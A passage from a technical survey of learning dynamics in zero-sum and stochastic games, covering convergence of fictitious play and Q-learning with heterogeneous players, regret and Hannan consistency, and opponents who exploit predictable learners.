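Arslantas and colleagues simulated a game with two states, two actions per player, a discount factor of 0.3 and a temperature of 0.002. They ran each of three pairings 30 times:

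- One player saw the opponent's actions and the other did not.
- One player saw the opponent's actions in every round and the other in about half of them.
- Both saw everything but used different step sizes, with α = 1/k^0.96 against 1/(0.92k)^0.96 and β = 1/k against 1/(0.96k).

The value estimates ended within the theoretical bounds in all three cases. Seeing half of the opponent's actions gave faster convergence than seeing none. The step sizes differ only slightly, by about 8% for α and 4% for β. For that pairing the formula allows an error of about 0.02, in a game whose payoffs go up to 1 in one state and 0.2 in the other.

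None of these theorems gives a rate of convergence. Arslantas and colleagues leave open how differences between the players affect the speed of learning, and whether similar results hold for gradient-based rules or for rules that store a strategy and update it slowly.

### One player much faster than the other

If the ratio of the step sizes goes to zero, d is zero and the conditions above cannot hold. Other proofs rely on one player learning much faster than the other. Leslie and Collins used this idea in 2003 for two-player zero-sum matrix games and for games in which any number of players receive identical payoffs.

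Suppose that the column player adjusts so fast that his strategy is always the smoothed best response y to the row player's current strategy x. Let f(x) = F(x, y) be her smoothed payoff against that response, where F is the objective that she maximises and he minimises. She moves slowly towards b₁, her own smoothed best response to y. Because y already minimises F, a small change in y has no first-order effect on f. Because F is concave in x, f rises at a rate of at least

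F(b₁, y) − F(x, y).

The first term is the most she can get against y, so it is at least the value of the smoothed game. The second term is f(x). Her shortfall from the value therefore shrinks at least as fast as e⁻ˢ, where s is time on her slow timescale. The payoff she can secure is a Lyapunov function on its own, so the proof doesn't need the two players' terms to cancel.

For players who follow the gradient of their payoffs, a difference in speed can be essential for convergence. In matching pennies, if the players choose heads with probabilities 1/2 + a and 1/2 + b, the row player's expected payoff is 4ab. When both follow their gradients at equal speed, a changes in proportion to b, and b in proportion to −a. The point (a, b) then circles the equilibrium at a constant distance, whereas a best-response rule adds a pull towards it.

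Now let the row player move at speed c₁ and the column player at a much higher speed c₂. The circle becomes an ellipse. Since b cannot exceed 1/2, a ends up no further from zero than

½ √(c₁/c₂).

If he learns 100 times as fast as she does, she stays within 0.05 of an even mix, her equilibrium strategy, while he keeps swinging between heads and tails and does not settle near his.

Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, prove a guarantee of this one-sided kind for stochastic games that end with some minimum probability after every round. The players repeat the game many times, and each sees the states, her own actions and her own payoffs. After each run, she shifts her strategy along an estimate of her payoff gradient. To bring the error down to ε, the slow player uses a step size of order ε^10.5 and the fast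 player one of order ε⁶. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the fast player's step size is about 32,000 times the slow player's.

On average over the runs, the slow player's strategies are then within ε of the best available guarantee, and the number of runs needed is polynomial in 1/ε and the size of the game. The theorem does not bound the error of the fast player's strategies. Daskalakis and colleagues compare the theorem with Anne Condon's 1990 result on games in which only one player moves in each state. In those games, the players can cycle forever if both compute best responses to each other in every run, but they converge if one computes best responses and the other improves her strategy step by step.

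They acknowledge that the players need a small amount of prior coordination to decide who is faster. They call a rule strongly independent if it needs no such agreement, and leave finding one as an open problem. Decentralised Q-learning later met that requirement.

Zhu, Tembine and Başar (2011), in *Heterogeneous Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games with Incomplete Information*, let players differ in both learning speed and learning rule. The state is drawn independently in every round and the players' strategies do not depend on it, so the game is in effect a matrix game with noisy payoffs. Players see only their own payoffs. One of the rules moves a stored strategy towards the logit response to payoff estimates. Another needs no estimates and shifts probability towards the action just played, in proportion to the payoff it earned. On average, this rule follows the replicator equation.

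They state as a theorem that several pairings of such rules lead to an approximate equilibrium if one player learns much faster than the other and both start with positive probabilities on all actions. The proof is brief and uses explicit solutions of each player's equations separately. The argument with f confirms the result for a slow replicator player and a fast logit player. Under the replicator equation, f rises at a rate equal to the variance of the payoffs across the slow player's actions, which is never negative.

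Zhu and colleagues apply the rules to a network defender and an attacker, with expected payoffs

| | Defend | Do not defend |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | 5 | 2 |
| **Do not attack** | 1 | 3 |

and random noise between −1 and 1 on every entry. At equilibrium the attacker attacks with probability 0.4, the defender defends with probability 0.2, and the value is 2.6. When both used the logit rule at temperature 0.05, play settled after about 6,000 rounds, and all four payoff estimates ended within 0.06 of the value, up to sign. A logit attacker and a replicator defender converged too. Zhu and colleagues argue that attackers and defenders will normally learn differently, because they differ in preferences, rationality and what they can observe. Their theorem still requires one of them to be much faster.

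### How people weigh the past

People in laboratory games differ in ways these theorems don't cover. In *Individual Learning in Normal Form Games*, Cheung and Friedman fitted a belief-learning model to each subject separately. Fictitious play, which has a long memory, described some subjects well. Others were closer to Cournot learning, in which a player responds only to the opponent's latest action, and some were in between. Versions of the model that gave everyone the same parameters fitted significantly worse and sometimes led to wrong conclusions.

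Some experiments also cast doubt on the assumption that all players use the same response rule. In constant-sum games with four and six actions, the average payoffs of subjects' own past actions predicted their choices better than best responses to the opponent's action frequencies did. It is therefore realistic to allow a mixture of belief-based and payoff-based learners, as Arslantas and colleagues do.

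Differences in memory are harder to handle. The theorems on unequal step sizes require both players' step sizes to go to zero, but a Cournot learner's step size is always 1, and the step size of a player who discounts the past by a fixed factor approaches a positive constant. If both players use small constant steps, W still falls along the continuous path, so by Hofbauer and Sorin's argument the players should stay near equilibrium. That argument does not apply when one player's memory is very short.

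In the diagonal game, let the row player use fictitious play and the column player Cournot learning, so that he always plays the opposite of her last action. Her belief stays close to the point where she is indifferent, and play soon falls into a cycle of six rounds:

| Round of the cycle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row player | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Column player | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
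| Her payoff | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

He plays his action 1 in a third of the rounds, as in equilibrium. She plays hers in two thirds of the rounds instead of one third, and the duality gap stays near 1/3. She earns 0.5 per round, less than the game's value of 2/3. Breaking ties in favour of action 2 leads to the same cycle. The game is zero-sum and each player uses a best-response rule that Cheung and Friedman observed in real subjects, but the players' average play does not approach equilibrium.

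## What a player is guaranteed when the opponent does not follow the rule

The Cournot learner in the last example reacts to the row player's moves without looking ahead. Other opponents never react, and some know the row player's rule and plan against it.

### Opponents who never change

If the opponent repeats one action, fictitious play eventually plays only best responses to it. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) contains a short proof. Against the repeated column, the best row earns at least some amount ε > 0 more per round than any row that is not a best response. Its total score therefore passes theirs after finitely many rounds, however far behind it starts, and stays ahead.

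The delay can be long if the opponent played differently before. In the diagonal game with payoffs 2 and 1, suppose the column player chooses action 1 for 100 rounds and action 2 from then on. After the first 100 rounds, row 1 has a score of 200 and row 2 has a score of 0, which then rises by one point per round. The row player therefore keeps playing row 1 for another 200 rounds and earns nothing during them.

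If the opponent draws his actions from a fixed mixed strategy y, his empirical frequencies converge to y by the law of large numbers. A row that is not a best response to y earns less against y by a fixed margin, so she stops choosing it once the frequencies are close enough to y. Suppose he chooses action 1 with probability 0.4. Row 1 is then the best response, and she plays it whenever the observed frequency of action 1 is above 1/3. The chance that this frequency is still below 1/3 is about 9% after 100 rounds and about 1 in 100,000 after 1,000.

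A player who smooths learns y in the same way, and under individual Q-learning her estimates converge to the expected payoffs Ay. In both cases her strategy approaches the logit response to y, which earns at most τ ln m less than the best response. In this example, the logit response earns 0.776 per round at temperature 0.1, and the best response earns 0.8. Arslantas and colleagues prove a similar result for all the rules in their family.

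### An opponent who predicts the next move

In some games, an opponent who predicts a fictitious player's actions can leave her with nothing. Change the larger payoff in the diagonal game from 2 to √2. The value is now 2 − √2 ≈ 0.586, and at equilibrium each player chooses action 1 with probability √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414. Because √2 is irrational, the row player's scores never tie after the first round. Suppose the column player always picks the column that pays her nothing:

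| Round | Score of row 1 | Score of row 2 | She plays | He plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Row 1 (tie) | Column 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | Row 2 | Column 1 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 1 | Row 1 | Column 2 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 2 | Row 2 | Column 1 |
| 5 | 2.83 | 2 | Row 1 | Column 2 |
| 6 | 2.83 | 3 | Row 2 | Column 1 |
| 7 | 4.24 | 3 | Row 1 | Column 2 |
| 8 | 4.24 | 4 | Row 1 | Column 2 |

She earns 0 in every round. His choices always raise the score of the row that is behind, so the two scores never differ by more than √2. The expected payoffs of the two rows therefore converge to the same value, and his frequencies converge to his equilibrium strategy, (0.414, 0.586).

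Her frequencies do not converge to her equilibrium strategy. She plays row 1 whenever he plays column 2, so her share of row 1 approaches 0.586 instead of 0.414, and the duality gap approaches 0.172. Her belief about his frequencies is correct in the limit and leads her to expect 0.586 per round, but fictitious play does not make her compare this with the zeros she receives.

A player who follows fictitious play can do badly even if the opponent does not predict her moves. *Consistency of vanishingly smooth fictitious play* (Faure and Benaïm, 2011) recounts a standard example in matching pennies, where the player earns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. She starts by believing that tails has probability 2/3, and the opponent alternates heads and tails, starting with heads. She picks the wrong side every time, although always playing heads would win half the rounds.

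She falls behind the best single row only when the row with the highest score changes. If the row she plays still has the highest score after the round, the highest score has risen by exactly what she earned. If another row overtakes it, the highest score may rise by more than she earned, but the excess is at most R, the largest difference between two payoffs. Her average payoff therefore falls short of the best single row's by at most R times the share of rounds in which another row takes the lead. In the √2 game this share is 83%. When two fictitious players meet in rock-paper-scissors, they repeat the same move for longer and longer runs, so the share and the shortfall both go to zero.

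Fudenberg and Levine (1995), in *Consistency and Cautious Fictitious Play*, likewise find that exact fictitious play performs well if it switches actions infrequently. *Belief Affirming* reports that a fictitious player's average payoff usually ends up matching what her beliefs lead her to expect. This is a fair description of play against most opponents, but an adversary will look for the cases where the two differ.

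### How smoothing limits the loss

A player's regret is the payoff of the best single action against the opponent's past frequencies, minus her own average payoff:

maxᵢ (Ay)ᵢ − (her average payoff so far).

A rule is consistent if, whatever the opponent does, the long-run upper limit of its regret is at most zero with probability one. It is η-consistent if that limit is at most η. Many researchers call consistent rules Hannan consistent, after James Hannan, who constructed such rules in 1957. In a zero-sum game, the best row against any frequencies of the opponent's actions earns at least the value v, so an η-consistent player earns at least v − η on average in the long run.

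In the √2 game, exact fictitious play has a regret of 0.586. Fudenberg and Levine (1995) point out in *Conditional Universal Consistency* that no deterministic rule can be consistent, because an opponent can predict its action and choose the worst reply for the player. Smoothed fictitious play draws its action at random, and they proved in their other 1995 paper that it is η-consistent for any η > 0 if the temperature is low enough.

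Their proof compares two running totals. Let W(y) be the highest smoothed payoff available against y, that is, the maximum of xᵀAy + τH(x), where H is the entropy. W(y) is at least the best ordinary payoff and exceeds it by at most τ ln m. Let yₜ be the opponent's frequencies after t rounds, x the player's logit response to them, and j the column he plays next. Then

(t + 1)W(yₜ₊₁) − tW(yₜ) ≤ xᵀAeⱼ + τH(x) + B/(t + 1),

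where B is a constant.

The frequencies move by (eⱼ − yₜ)/(t + 1). Since x is already optimal, adjusting it has no first-order effect, so W changes by about xᵀA(eⱼ − yₜ)/(t + 1). The curvature of W adds at most B/(t + 1)². Multiplying by t + 1 and adding W(yₜ) = xᵀAyₜ + τH(x) cancels xᵀAyₜ and leaves the right-hand side.

The term xᵀAeⱼ is her expected payoff in the round, whichever column he picked, because he has to choose before she draws her action, even if he knows her probabilities. Over T rounds, the terms with B sum to about B ln T, so their average goes to zero as T grows. Her actual average payoff also approaches the average of her expected payoffs. Her long-run regret is therefore at most τ ln m.

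Under exact fictitious play, W is the highest payoff, which has a kink wherever two rows tie. The error does not shrink with t at a kink, and the opponent in the √2 game keeps her there.

At temperature 0.1, the minimum of W in the √2 game is 0.654. Subtracting τ ln 2 = 0.069 leaves a long-run guarantee of at least 0.584 per round against any opponent, which is almost the full value. Lower temperatures improve this guarantee, but it takes longer to reach because B = R²/(2τ) grows as τ falls. At temperature 0.1, the terms with B can still add about 0.075 to her regret after 1,000 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000.

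The player can remove the remaining regret by letting the temperature fall to zero, if it falls slowly enough. Faure and Benaïm show this in answer to a question from Drew Fudenberg and Satoru Takahashi. The rule is fully consistent if the temperature after n rounds is at least 1/nᵛ for some exponent v below 1, so 1/√n qualifies. With a temperature of 1/n, the rule can fail. Against the opponent who alternates heads and tails, the player then wins with probability 0.417 in odd rounds and 0.339 in even rounds, which leaves a regret of about 0.12.

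*Sampled Fictitious Play is Hannan Consistent* (2016) proves that a player can also achieve full consistency by making an exact best response to a random sample of past rounds.

Consistency is still a modest standard. Against an opponent who alternates forever, it requires her to win only half the rounds, although the pattern is obvious. Fudenberg and Levine therefore let the player sort past rounds into categories, for example by the opponent's previous action, and use smoothed fictitious play separately in each one. Against the alternating opponent she then wins nearly every round. They bound the long-run regret within categories by

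2τ ln m + B/(1 + n₀),

where n₀ is the smallest number of imaginary rounds with which any category starts. The number of categories must grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

### Does individual Q-learning have such a guarantee?

The convergence theorem for individual Q-learning assumes that both players use it. With a step size of α = 1/t, however, the consistency argument for smoothed fictitious play also applies to Q-learning against any opponent, because the row player's estimates move on average like the expected payoffs that a smoothed fictitious player computes from her tally of the opponent's past actions. If the temperature stays fixed and the estimates stay bounded, the noise averages out, and the long-run regret is again at most τ ln m.

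The guarantee may take a very long time to become useful, because at low temperatures a player may hardly ever try some of her actions. *Stochastic Approximations and Differential Inclusions, Part II* (Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sorin) proves consistency for smoothed fictitious play by allowing the opponent's frequencies to move in any direction at each moment, and extends the results to players with less information.

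The argument fails for ordinary Q-learning, which omits the division. Its estimate for an action averages payoffs only over the rounds in which the player chose that action. An opponent who knows the player's probabilities can play differently in rounds when the player is likely to choose it, which distorts the comparison between actions.

### Opponents who steer a learner on purpose

Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin (2024), in *Strategizing against Q-learners*, study an opponent of this kind. The learner uses ordinary Q-learning with a constant step size of 0.05 and a temperature of 0.01. The strategic player knows the game and the learner's rule and sees all actions, so she can reproduce the learner's estimates exactly. She treats these estimates as the state of a system that her actions control. She divides the possible estimates into a grid and computes the plan with the highest discounted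 payoff, with a discount factor of 0.8.

In a random zero-sum game with four actions per player, the strategic player earned 0.534 per round, compared with 0.4465 when she also used Q-learning. The learner lost exactly what she gained. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two Q-learners cooperated in 95% of rounds. When the strategic player replaced one of them, cooperation fell to 60%, and her payoff rose from 0.104 to 0.205 because she often defected while the learner cooperated.

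These gains come from one plan, and a better plan might earn more. At these settings the bound on the grid error is far larger than any possible payoff, so it cannot be used to judge how close the plan is to the best one. With a discount factor of 0.8, the first ten rounds carry 89% of the weight, so the payoffs mostly measure early exploitation.

Vundurthy, Kanellopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent Players in a Fictitious Play Framework*, let a player who knows both payoff matrices face a fictitious player. In their example, which is not zero-sum, each cell lists her payoff and then his:

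| | L | B | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 6, 10 | 10, 7 | 8, 2 |
| **D** | 5, 1 | 15, 8 | 7, 9 |

If both players use fictitious play, they settle on U and L, and she earns 6. If she always plays D, he moves to R, and she earns 7. He prefers B when the share of U in her past play is between 1/6 and 7/10. By repeating the sequence U, D, D, D, D, D, she keeps that share at or just above 1/6 and earns 14.17 on average, while his payoff falls from 10 to 7.83. To find such a mix, she solves one linear program for each of his actions to find her best strategy among those to which that action is a best response.

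In a zero-sum game this method gains nothing, because a player whose opponent best-responds to her true frequencies gets at most the value of the game. Vundurthy and colleagues also state that her optimal strategy keeps him playing a single action in the long run. That does not carry over to players who choose simultaneously, because the column player in the √2 game loses nothing by making the row player switch.

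In Brown's alternating form, the fictitious player responds to his opponent's latest action as well as her earlier ones. His total payoff therefore never falls below his highest score, where an action's score is the total it would have earned against all her actions so far. If this holds after one round, it holds after the next, because the action he plays in the next round has the highest score at the end of that round. He has no regret, but only because he moves second.

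*The Optimal Strategy against Hedge Algorithm in Repeated Games* (2023) cites related work, including a proof by Deng and colleagues that, under mild assumptions, a player facing a consistent learner can secure at least what she would earn by announcing her strategy first and letting the learner respond. In a zero-sum game, that payoff is only the value of the game.

### Independent players

The convergence theorems for exact fictitious play poorly predict play between opponents who understand each other's rule. In the √2 game, a column player who follows fictitious play against a fictitious row player loses 0.586 per round on average, and he can cut this loss to zero by abandoning the rule. Vundurthy and colleagues remark that assuming all players follow the rule requires a form of cooperation among players who otherwise do not cooperate.

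When both players use smoothed fictitious play at a low temperature τ, neither can gain much by switching to another rule. While both use it, the column player loses at most v + τ ln n per round in the long run. If he switches, the row player still receives at least v − τ ln m. Switching therefore gains him at most τ(ln m + ln n) per round, which is about 0.014 when each player has two actions and τ = 0.01.

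Consistency also gives a route to equilibrium that does not require a common rule. Suppose the row player's regret is at most η₁ and the column player's at most η₂, and let g be the average payment from him to her. Then max Ay − g ≤ η₁ and g − min Aᵀx ≤ η₂. Adding the two lines gives

max Ay − min Aᵀx ≤ η₁ + η₂,

and the left side is the duality gap of their frequencies. If she uses smoothed fictitious play at temperature 0.05 with two actions and he best-responds to random samples of the past, the gap eventually falls to 0.035 or less. The result concerns only the averages, and it needs both players to have little regret. If he always plays column 1 in the √2 game, she earns close to 1.41 per round, and their frequencies stay far from equilibrium for as long as he continues.
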